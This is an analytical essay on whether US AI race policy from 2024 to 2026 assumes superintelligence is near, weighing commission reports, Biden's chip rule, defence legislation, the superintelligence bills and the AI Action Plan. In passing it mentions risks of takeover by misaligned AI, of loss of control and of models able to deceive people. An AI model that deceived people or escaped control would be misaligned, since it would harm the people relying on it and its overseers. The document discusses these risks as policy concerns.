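# Does official United States AI race policy assume that superintelligence is near?

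## Two readings of the AI race and how to tell them apart

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing it to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since 2024 official advisers, and then the president, have said that the country must win. In July 2025 President Donald Trump declared that America had started the race and was "going to win it". It is less clear what winning would mean. Axios's *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that people who promote the idea have in mind some mixture of research breakthroughs, control of technical standards and being first to AGI or superintelligence.

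People can want to "win the AI race" for different reasons. Some may think that AI equal or far superior to human minds is likely within years, and that whoever gets it first will hold lasting power. This is the superintelligence premise. Others may want what governments have usually wanted from a new technology, such as market share, influence over standards, more science and better weapons. This is the ordinary-competition reading.

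A government that expects a rival to gain permanent supremacy within a few years has reason to make sacrifices, and even accept some risk of war, that would be absurd for a larger share of the cloud-computing market. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) warn in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a strategy built on the wrong assumption would waste resources and could lose the United States its lead. Sullivan had to make such choices as national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

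### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Some writers use a stricter definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. (The federal government's "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words, has since September 2026 been its official name for AI of any kind.)

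Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by AI's effects rather than its abilities, so AI could transform a country without being smarter than the country's best scientists, if enough firms and armies used it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate to all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the standard was "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the holder as able to secure the outcomes it prefers, and adds that it can keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any country could gain such an advantage, because it would first have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level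 it could tolerate.

### The case from superintelligence

The most useful statement of this case is by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out to refute it. They use the name AGI Racing for the view that some actor, usually the United States government, should race to AGI. By their definition, an actor is racing if its main reason for what it does about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time, is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such an actor will prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own developers and slowing its competitors, unless something more important outweighs these aims. The view rests on the following four assumptions, stated as they apply to the United States.

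1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. American security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor, most often China in these arguments, is racing to AGI or is likely to start.

The argument rests mostly on the claim about decisive advantage. Proponents reason that AGI could do most or all labour, that large numbers of AGI systems working together would enormously speed up growth and invention, and that economic and technical superiority turns into military superiority. Many add an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on, until a lead of months becomes impossible to close.

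Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this outlook the dominance doctrine and point out that it also assumes the winner can keep superintelligence under control. Without that assumption, much the same forecast supports what they call the extinction doctrine, which holds that no country wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the strategic logic of a race as a table of payoffs. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether the other races (2 against 0) or not (4 against 3), so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

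They object that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including preventive war, nuclear instability and a takeover by AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Racing also leaves less time for the laws and safety research that might prevent them. They therefore lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to dominate. A small lead may not give a decisive advantage, and rivals can sabotage data centres or steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3.

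At that point, racing while the rival holds back has the same payoff as mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing still has the higher payoff (1 against 0). The case against racing therefore needs the further claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race. With the payoffs at this stage of their argument, restraint is better only if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. That threshold is not an estimate, because they intend the order of the payoffs and not their size, but it shows that this claim is the most vulnerable part of the argument. They support the claim by pointing out that the United States and China are not yet in a race to AGI, and that an American sprint could start one. They would prefer international cooperation, with verification and enforcement, and perhaps some carefully limited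 deterrence.

### The case from ordinary competition

The other case can take the same form.

1. AI is a powerful general technology whose effects arrive as companies, agencies and armed forces put it to use, over many years.
2. A country that leads in AI gains customers, influence over standards, scientific results and military strength, all of which rivals can match or win back.
3. American security and prosperity depend in good part on holding those gains.
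4. China is competing for them too.

*AGI is not a milestone*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that even the arrival of AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, takes decades. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise argues that national security circles are preparing for a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years, when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) counts five separate races with China, and the race to AGI is only one of them. Others concern the use of AI in the economy and in national security organisations.

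In both lists, China is the rival, leadership in AI matters to security and prosperity, and officials have a reason to hurry. The lists differ on how soon AI will match or far exceed people, and on whether a lead can become permanent. Because of the second difference, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count ordinary competition as AGI Racing. They argue that "there is no GDP race" because a race needs a finish, which a decisive strategic advantage would provide.

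People can hold one of the disputed beliefs without the other. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who takes AI seriously but expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, much as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. RAND researchers have modelled competing blocs and found several routes to a lead that grows irreversibly. On some of these routes, the returns from wide deployment fund further investment, so an early advantage compounds. We therefore can't tell whether an official accepts the whole superintelligence premise just because they expect AGI soon or talk about market share.

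### What counts as official policy

US policy documents differ greatly in legal force. A statute, which Congress passes and the president signs or Congress enacts over a veto, holds until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Only a statute can appropriate public money, so a large government crash programme would need Congress to fund it.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds them as far as the Constitution and existing statutes allow, but it cannot change a statute, and a later president can cancel it. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, as Transformer notes. Agencies also issue rules under powers that statutes give them. Most export controls, which limit sales of chips and similar goods abroad, are rules of this kind, and companies must obey them.

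A strategy, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out what an administration intends. It has no legal force of its own and takes effect only as agencies turn it into orders, rules and spending. A commission's advice is not binding, even if Congress created the commission. The 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI was advice of this kind. An official's remark commits, at most, the official who made it.

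However, an unguarded remark with no legal force may reveal a belief far better than a statute that hundreds of legislators voted for, each for their own reasons. The best evidence of what policy assumes is an order or rule that has real consequences and whose drafters explained why they wanted it. A commission's recommendation about AGI proves that the idea had reached Congress's advisers, but not that any president acted on it.

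### Four tests

The easiest test is whether officials write about AGI or superintelligence, and how they define it. The word "race" alone is weak evidence. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. But Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", writes in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that the metaphor is especially inapt because nobody knows where the finish is, and that a more exact title would not have fit on the page. Officials have also used the phrase to justify opposite policies. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Other officials have cited it as a reason to keep chips from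 China.

A policy's stated goal and time scale give a little more evidence of which reading fits. "Acquire AGI before China does" sets a threshold for winning, and if superintelligence is near, that threshold is a few years away. Export share, adoption by agencies and scientific output have no such threshold. Deadlines alone are weak evidence, because administrations want results before the next election whatever they believe about AI.

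A better test is whether a measure would make sense if superintelligence were not near. Sullivan and Feldman define eight possible worlds by three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They then work out which policies fit each world. Chips, data centres and energy matter in most of them, so a government's decision to streamline permits for data centres is almost no evidence of which world it thinks it is in. Other measures are better evidence for one reading over the other.

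| Measure | If superintelligence is near and decisive | If AI is an ordinary strategic technology | Does it separate the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres | Needed to train the winning system | Needed to build and sell AI services | Hardly |
| Denying advanced chips to rivals | As strict as officials can enforce | Useful up to a point, at the price of lost sales | Partly, by strictness |
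| Guarding model weights | Urgent, with secrecy close to military standards | Worth about as much as other trade and cyber secrets | Partly, by the level of security |
| Taking control of laboratories | A serious option | Very hard to justify | Strongly, if it happens |

Analysts disagree about whether chip controls make sense without superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman still see value in them, provided that breakthroughs are hard to copy, because they slow China down. The benefit shrinks if copying is easy. Transformer therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the logic of choking China's chip supply "starts to unravel" once AGI is no longer the finish line, and that victory then means selling American technology as widely as possible. The controls may also backfire, since the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* predicts that denial will speed up China's work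 on its own chips. A ban on only the very best chips is compatible with either reading. A near-total ban, which officials keep up while American firms lose sales and China's chipmakers gain, is much easier to explain if they think the next few years will decide everything.

If the government took control of the AI laboratories, that would be evidence that its policy assumes superintelligence is near, because ordinary competition would hardly explain the move. The absence of a takeover would be only weak evidence against that assumption, since Sullivan and Feldman reserve a "Manhattan Project 2.0" for a world in which superintelligence is reachable and hard to copy, and China is making an all-out effort to build it. If China is not racing, they think such a project would probably be unnecessary even with superintelligence in reach.

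The last test is what officials give up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down. The concept comes from the study of threats and promises between states, but it also applies here. Officials who forgo revenue or quarrel with allies over a belief probably hold it. However, the sacrifice has to be larger than ordinary competition would justify. The people who decide also have to bear the loss themselves, and an official who blocks a chip company's sale may not.

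### A worked example

These tests all apply what intelligence analysts call diagnosticity. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 book for CIA analysts, explains the idea using the example of a fever. A high temperature strongly suggests that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them, however much of it they have. The chapter suggests asking how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

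The numbers that follow are an illustration and estimate nothing. Suppose that an observer begins undecided and gives the superintelligence premise a 50% chance of lying behind American policy. The government then approves the sale of advanced chips to a rival. The observer thinks that a government acting on the premise would do so with probability 0.2, and a government not acting on it with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

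(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

The probability of the premise falls to 25%. If the news had instead been faster permits for data centres, which the observer expects with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis, the result would be 0.45 ÷ 0.90, and the probability would stay at 50%. More news of this kind would not change it.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. At 0.2 to 0.6, even odds become one to three, or 25%, and a second, unrelated decision with the same ratio would make them one to nine, or 10%. Two sales that the same official approved for the same reason should count as little more than one. The 0.2 is the figure most open to dispute, because somebody might believe superintelligence is near and still sell chips to keep the rival dependent on American hardware. An observer who finds that plausible might raise the 0.2 to 0.5, which would give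 about 45% after one sale.

A strategy that never mentions superintelligence does count against the premise that it is near, since Heuer tells analysts to note evidence that ought to be there and is missing. But he also tells them to distinguish an unproven hypothesis from a disproved one, particularly where somebody may have a motive to conceal. Officials who expected a decisive American advantage would have such a motive, because Patell and Guest argue that other states might be tempted into preventive war if they came to fear one.

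## Official papers that name AGI, 2024 to 2026

The idea that superintelligence is near reached a wide public in June 2024, five months before anything like it appeared in an official American recommendation. That month, according to Fortune (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay online. He had worked at OpenAI and was little known outside AI safety circles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might set up and protect a project to build superintelligence, credits the essay with bringing talk of a "Manhattan Project" for it into the mainstream. The name refers to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

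### From compute trends to a government project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) starts from compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and that more efficient algorithms add about the same again. Together, these trends multiply a model's effective compute by about ten each year, and by about 10,000 over four years. He then adds gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that works through a long task by itself.

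Aschenbrenner compared the abilities of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to a preschooler's, and those of GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027 and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". But the first two trends measure what goes into a model, and he links them to a school age by analogy, so both could continue as he drew them and AGI could still arrive later. Two months after the essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) argued more broadly in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need further scrutiny.

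Aschenbrenner expected progress to speed up once AGI existed. He thought hundreds of millions of AGI systems could do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, producing superintelligence. Whoever held it would, in his view, have a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still win the race, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that it might steal what it needed. He concluded that the government would intervene, and that some form of state AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence.

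This is the full superintelligence premise with dates, and it includes all four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim about the project "descriptive", meaning that he was predicting what the government would do, whether or not anyone liked it.

Somebody in government could believe nearly everything in *Situational Awareness* and still see no need for a state project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AGI may come from a huge increase in spending and compute, and that it will be essential to military competition, but denies that the state must therefore take over the laboratories. AGI might be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of different producers combine with their own tools and infrastructure. Governments could then keep their military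 uses secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies the intelligence. They treat most military technologies this way, and the atomic bomb was an unusual case.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ...". This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security.

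As part of this proposal, the commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and provide money for them, though it named no sum. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines whose orders manufacturers must fill first.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the programme had succeeded. The second part also describes something well beyond the usual meaning of AGI and close to superintelligence.

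The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* mentions AGI only in the recommendation itself. The evidence behind the recommendation covers chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses of AI. The commission cited an estimate that Chinese firms were around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67% of the world's cloud market, against roughly 8% for China's three largest. The chairman of Alibaba, one of those three, thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind American ones. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI, and the largest share of these was for autonomous vehicles.

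These findings give the United States good reason to compete with China in AI. The commission also wrote that a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power", which partly supports the premise. But the chapter does not show that AGI was near or that China was trying to build it first. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless said that "China is racing towards AGI", in a Reuters story that XM republished as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

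Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, was more candid about the reasoning. He told Axios (2025) that when he proposed the idea, he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is a reasonable precaution against a threat that is hard to see. However, a lack of evidence cannot weaken the argument, and the same argument would equally justify a crash programme in several other technologies.

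Critics also found mistakes that cast doubt on how much the commission knew about AI. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes don't undermine the figures on chips or cloud computing, but they matter because the document's top recommendation is to organize a national effort around a concept from AI research.

Kuiken's idea was milder than Aschenbrenner's project. He described contracts with AI companies, noting that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry, and did not propose that the state take control of the laboratories. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks "along the way" and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. Helberg's example of how government and industry might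 work together was faster permits for data centres, which fits either reading of the race.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were approving 32 recommendations at once, so the vote doesn't show that each of them expected AGI soon. Congress did not have to follow the advice and has not set up the programme. In January 2025, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, published by a private group called the Special Competitive Studies Project, urged the government to organize AGI "moonshots", also on the model of the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 used the same comparison for a programme of scientific research.

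*Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, focuses less on a race to AGI than the commission's earlier work did. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but the main concern it raises is ordinary competition from China's factories. As Chinese manufacturers use AI, they collect industrial data that rivals lack, and controls on the chips used for training may not stop them.

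### Biden's memorandum and chip rule

President Biden's last measures on AI had much more legal force than the commission's report. In October 2024, a month before the commission reported, Biden signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to adopt AI faster and protect it better. The memorandum was about "frontier AI models", general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. Which systems count as frontier models changes as the technology improves, and applying the term doesn't require a judgment about how near AGI is.

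Biden's officials did expect large advances. The memorandum told the government's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, including helping with cyberattacks, helping with biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous harmful behaviour. Testers were also to check whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities. This is a cautious version of the feedback that Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion depends on. The officials thought it plausible enough to test for, but they did not predict it.

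In January 2025 the Commerce Department went further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could trade advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department justified these controls by citing what advanced models might do for weapons programmes, cyber operations and surveillance.

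The AI Diffusion Rule assumed that more compute would continue to produce more dangerous models, and that chips would remain scarce enough for the United States to decide who got them. The superintelligence premise requires both assumptions, but they also fit a long contest over a powerful military technology. The rule's strictness is better evidence that officials accepted the premise. It limited sales even to friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, despite strong objections from American chipmakers. Officials who saw AI as just another export industry would probably not have wanted such limits. But the Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office and left its successors to handle the disputes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it, and later made its own decisions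 on chip sales.

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, explained the administration's thinking in a speech on the day Biden released the memorandum. He said that some of the scientists and entrepreneurs he had met expected AI to improve exponentially, perhaps within the decade, while others expected it to level off, and that the government had to prepare for the whole range. He sounded more alarmed in an interview days before he left office, when he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. Still, he did not commit to a date for AGI, and the eight possible worlds that he and Feldman described in 2026 reflect the same uncertainty.

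Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was more definite after he left office. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he disliked the term AGI, but that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. He expected them to bring profound economic, military and intelligence advantages, and thought it fundamental to national security that the United States stay in the lead. This comes close to the full premise, although staying in the lead is a weaker aim than gaining a permanent advantage. If Buchanan held the same view in office, the memorandum understated what at least one of the people responsible for it believed.

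The interview appeared under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In a LessWrong discussion of the same title, a commenter replied that the government plainly did not know this. The commenter argued that officials who took the laboratories' own forecasts seriously would have nationalized or banned the work, and that the government's indecision showed it had not grasped what was coming. This argument leaves out officials who are unsure. An official who sees a 30% chance of AGI within four years has good reason to tighten chip controls and test models, but much less reason to seize companies. Still, the comment points to a real gap between what Buchanan said and what the administration was prepared to do.

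### AGI in the defence act

Congress named AGI in a law enacted in December 2025. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 (Public Law 119-60, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it jointly, and most of the other named members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and senior Pentagon officials.

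*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), available in AGORA, gives the committee six duties. It must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must analyse which technologies could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons", and study what adversaries are doing, including "any pursuit" of AGI. The other three duties concern the effects of advanced AI on military command, a strategy for adopting it under human control, and defences against its use by adversaries. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

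Section 1535 does not define AGI. It defines only "artificial intelligence", for which it refers to an earlier act, and "innovation ecosystem". A similar Senate bill, S. 2604, defined AGI as AI systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to a summary by ModernAction, a site that tracks legislation. That bill would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", as Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense* records. The act dropped the words "general intelligence" from the committee's name and kept them only in its duties. Because the act has no definition of AGI, the Pentagon can choose its own, and that choice will to some extent determine whether AGI looks close.

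The wording suggests that Congress regarded AGI as possible and worth planning for. "Could enable" and "any pursuit" leave open whether AGI will arrive and whether China is trying to build it. The planning also takes only a few dozen hours of senior officers' time, and armed forces routinely plan for things they don't expect. Lawfare notes that many of the act's other AI provisions deal with current capabilities. In one of the more forward-looking provisions, Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states. If legislators had believed that a rival could win lasting supremacy by stealing model weights, they would probably have made the protection compulsory.

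### Two bills to restrain superintelligence

The members of Congress who write most explicitly about superintelligence tend to want limits on it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers to submit any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

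The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and can modify itself in ways that might escape human control. The first two criteria describe AGI more than anything far beyond it. The bill would require the Energy Department to prepare options, up to nationalization, for use if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A state takeover of the laboratories would be the strongest evidence that policy assumes superintelligence is near, but the senators contemplated it only as a contingency plan to prevent or manage superintelligence. They treated superintelligence as a serious possibility without assuming that it was near.

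Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further a year later, proposing to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026, when it did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It has not become law either.

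*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

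The Sanders-Casar bill defines a system as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". A system also qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This second test is very easy to meet, because the system need not be better than people at anything, and "a broad range" is less than the "most domains" of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A court might well find that models already on sale meet it. The commission's AGI, which has to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, is far more powerful than the superintelligence this bill would ban.

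Of these papers, the Sanders-Casar proposal comes closest to assuming that superintelligence is near. Its sponsors want to halt work already under way, and Sanders argued that AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control. But the sponsors reject the idea that the United States should get to superintelligence first. They want American diplomats to seek a worldwide ban, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on limits to AI. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one too.

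## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration's own AI strategy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It began with an executive order of 23 January 2025, three days after Trump took office. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025).

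Although "dominance" could mean permanent supremacy, the verb "sustain" suggests that it means a lead the United States already had. In January 2025 the country had the leading laboratories and chip designers but could not dictate to China. Trump did not define dominance, and he took his definition of AI from an existing statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, from a spam filter to a superintelligence.

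Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to identify agency actions under Biden's revoked AI order that might hinder American dominance, so that the agencies could suspend or revise those actions. The deadline fell on 22 July, and the White House published the plan the next day.

### Vance's speech in Paris

While this work was going on, Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's approach to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He wanted American AI to be the standard everywhere, with few rules, no ideological slant and benefits for workers. He compared AI to the steam engine and to Bessemer steel, the first steel cheap enough for mass use. He also cited an estimate that the world would spend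 about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States.

Britain's early lead in steam engines made it rich and powerful for decades, but other countries copied the engines and caught up. Someone who expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the rest would probably have compared AI to the atomic bomb, as the commission had three months earlier, rather than to the steam engine.

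Vance also promised that AI would "never replace human beings" and complained that AI industry leaders miss the point when they talk about replacing workers. The promise is only weak evidence that he did not believe AGI was near. A politician who expected AGI would also have reason to reassure workers, and might think that people will keep their jobs even when machines could do them.

In other passages, Vance described higher stakes. He said that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that the administration would block adversaries' routes to AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He ended by warning that holding back on AI would affect not only GDP or the stock market but also the future of what the American founders had begun. The language is grand, but it concerns the consequences of timidity, and he did not predict that a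 rival would overpower the United States.

Vance also told his audience to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, because the rules may benefit the company rather than the public. Within about a month, three leading AI developers had sent the White House their advice on the AI Action Plan.

### What the AI companies forecast

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had invited the public to comment in February. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied on 6 March with the most definite forecast of the three. Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It meant systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software that a person working at a computer can use, work by themselves on complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots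 through digital connections. It compared the result to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such systems would be at least AGI in the usual sense, and a very large number of them working together might come close to superintelligence.

The filing also contains a later forecast, which Anthropic treated as nearly certain. It told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. The filing presented the earlier date only as a possibility, but in its public summary Anthropic dropped the "could" and wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027".

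OpenAI's filing of 13 March discusses AGI more but its timing less. The company's vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane, wrote that America's AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" but gave no year. Lehane (2025) did say that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. That is the target year of China's 2017 plan, so it is evidence about Chinese ambition, not about when AGI will arrive. Lehane also asked the government to protect people's freedom to benefit from AGI, whereas OpenAI's vaguer public version refers to their freedom to benefit from "AI as it advances" (OpenAI, 2025).

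Lehane supported the claim that AGI was approaching with three rules drawn from OpenAI's work:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The price of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. Computers take less and less time to beat people at a new test. They once needed 20 years, then five, and by 2025 only one or two.

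Under the first rule, a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to get by spending alone. Intelligence would rise by one equal step each time resources grew tenfold, so two steps would take a hundred times the original resources. A rival with half the leader's resources would be less than a third of a step behind, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. Lehane's answer was that the social and economic value of each equal step grows faster than exponentially. He stated this as OpenAI's belief and gave no evidence for it. If he is right, a narrow lead in intelligence could be enormously valuable.

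His requests were much more ordinary than his forecast, and a government could have agreed to nearly all of them without considering AGI. He wanted relief from state AI laws, the right to train models on copyrighted work, more power lines, faster government purchasing and an export policy with "a commercial growth lens". He divided the world by the size of the market that American AI firms could hope to serve.

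Google's forecast was the least specific. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, without a date, in a remark that "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" calls for new government efforts to secure American leadership. The company did give figures for the next few years, including a projection that the power demand of AI data centres worldwide would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. It thought policymakers had long paid too much attention to AI's risks, and it complained that Biden's chip rule burdened American cloud companies.

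The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also raised the subject. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* cited forecasts of a weaker AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at computers, as early as 2026. They put "strong" AGI, including robots that could assemble a car from written instructions, in 2030.

The drafters therefore had dated forecasts of AGI in papers written for this purpose, so unfamiliarity with the term cannot explain why they left it out.

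### The plan's reasons for racing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the title "Winning the Race" and the names of presidential advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security). It has 28 pages and more than 90 recommended actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

The AI Action Plan groups its actions under three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, scientific data and the use of AI by companies, agencies and the armed forces. The second, infrastructure, covers permits for data centres, a bigger electric grid, chip factories, and training for the electricians and technicians who will build these. The third, international diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI to friendly countries, controls on what China can buy, the evaluation of dangerous models, and measures against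 biological attacks.

Near its start, the AI Action Plan explained the race by saying that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Size is a matter of degree, and a country with the largest ecosystem can later lose that position. Nothing in this explanation depends on reaching a particular ability first. The plan also compared the contest to the space race, which did have a finish line, the moon landing, but gave the winner prestige and technology and no power to dictate to the Soviet Union.

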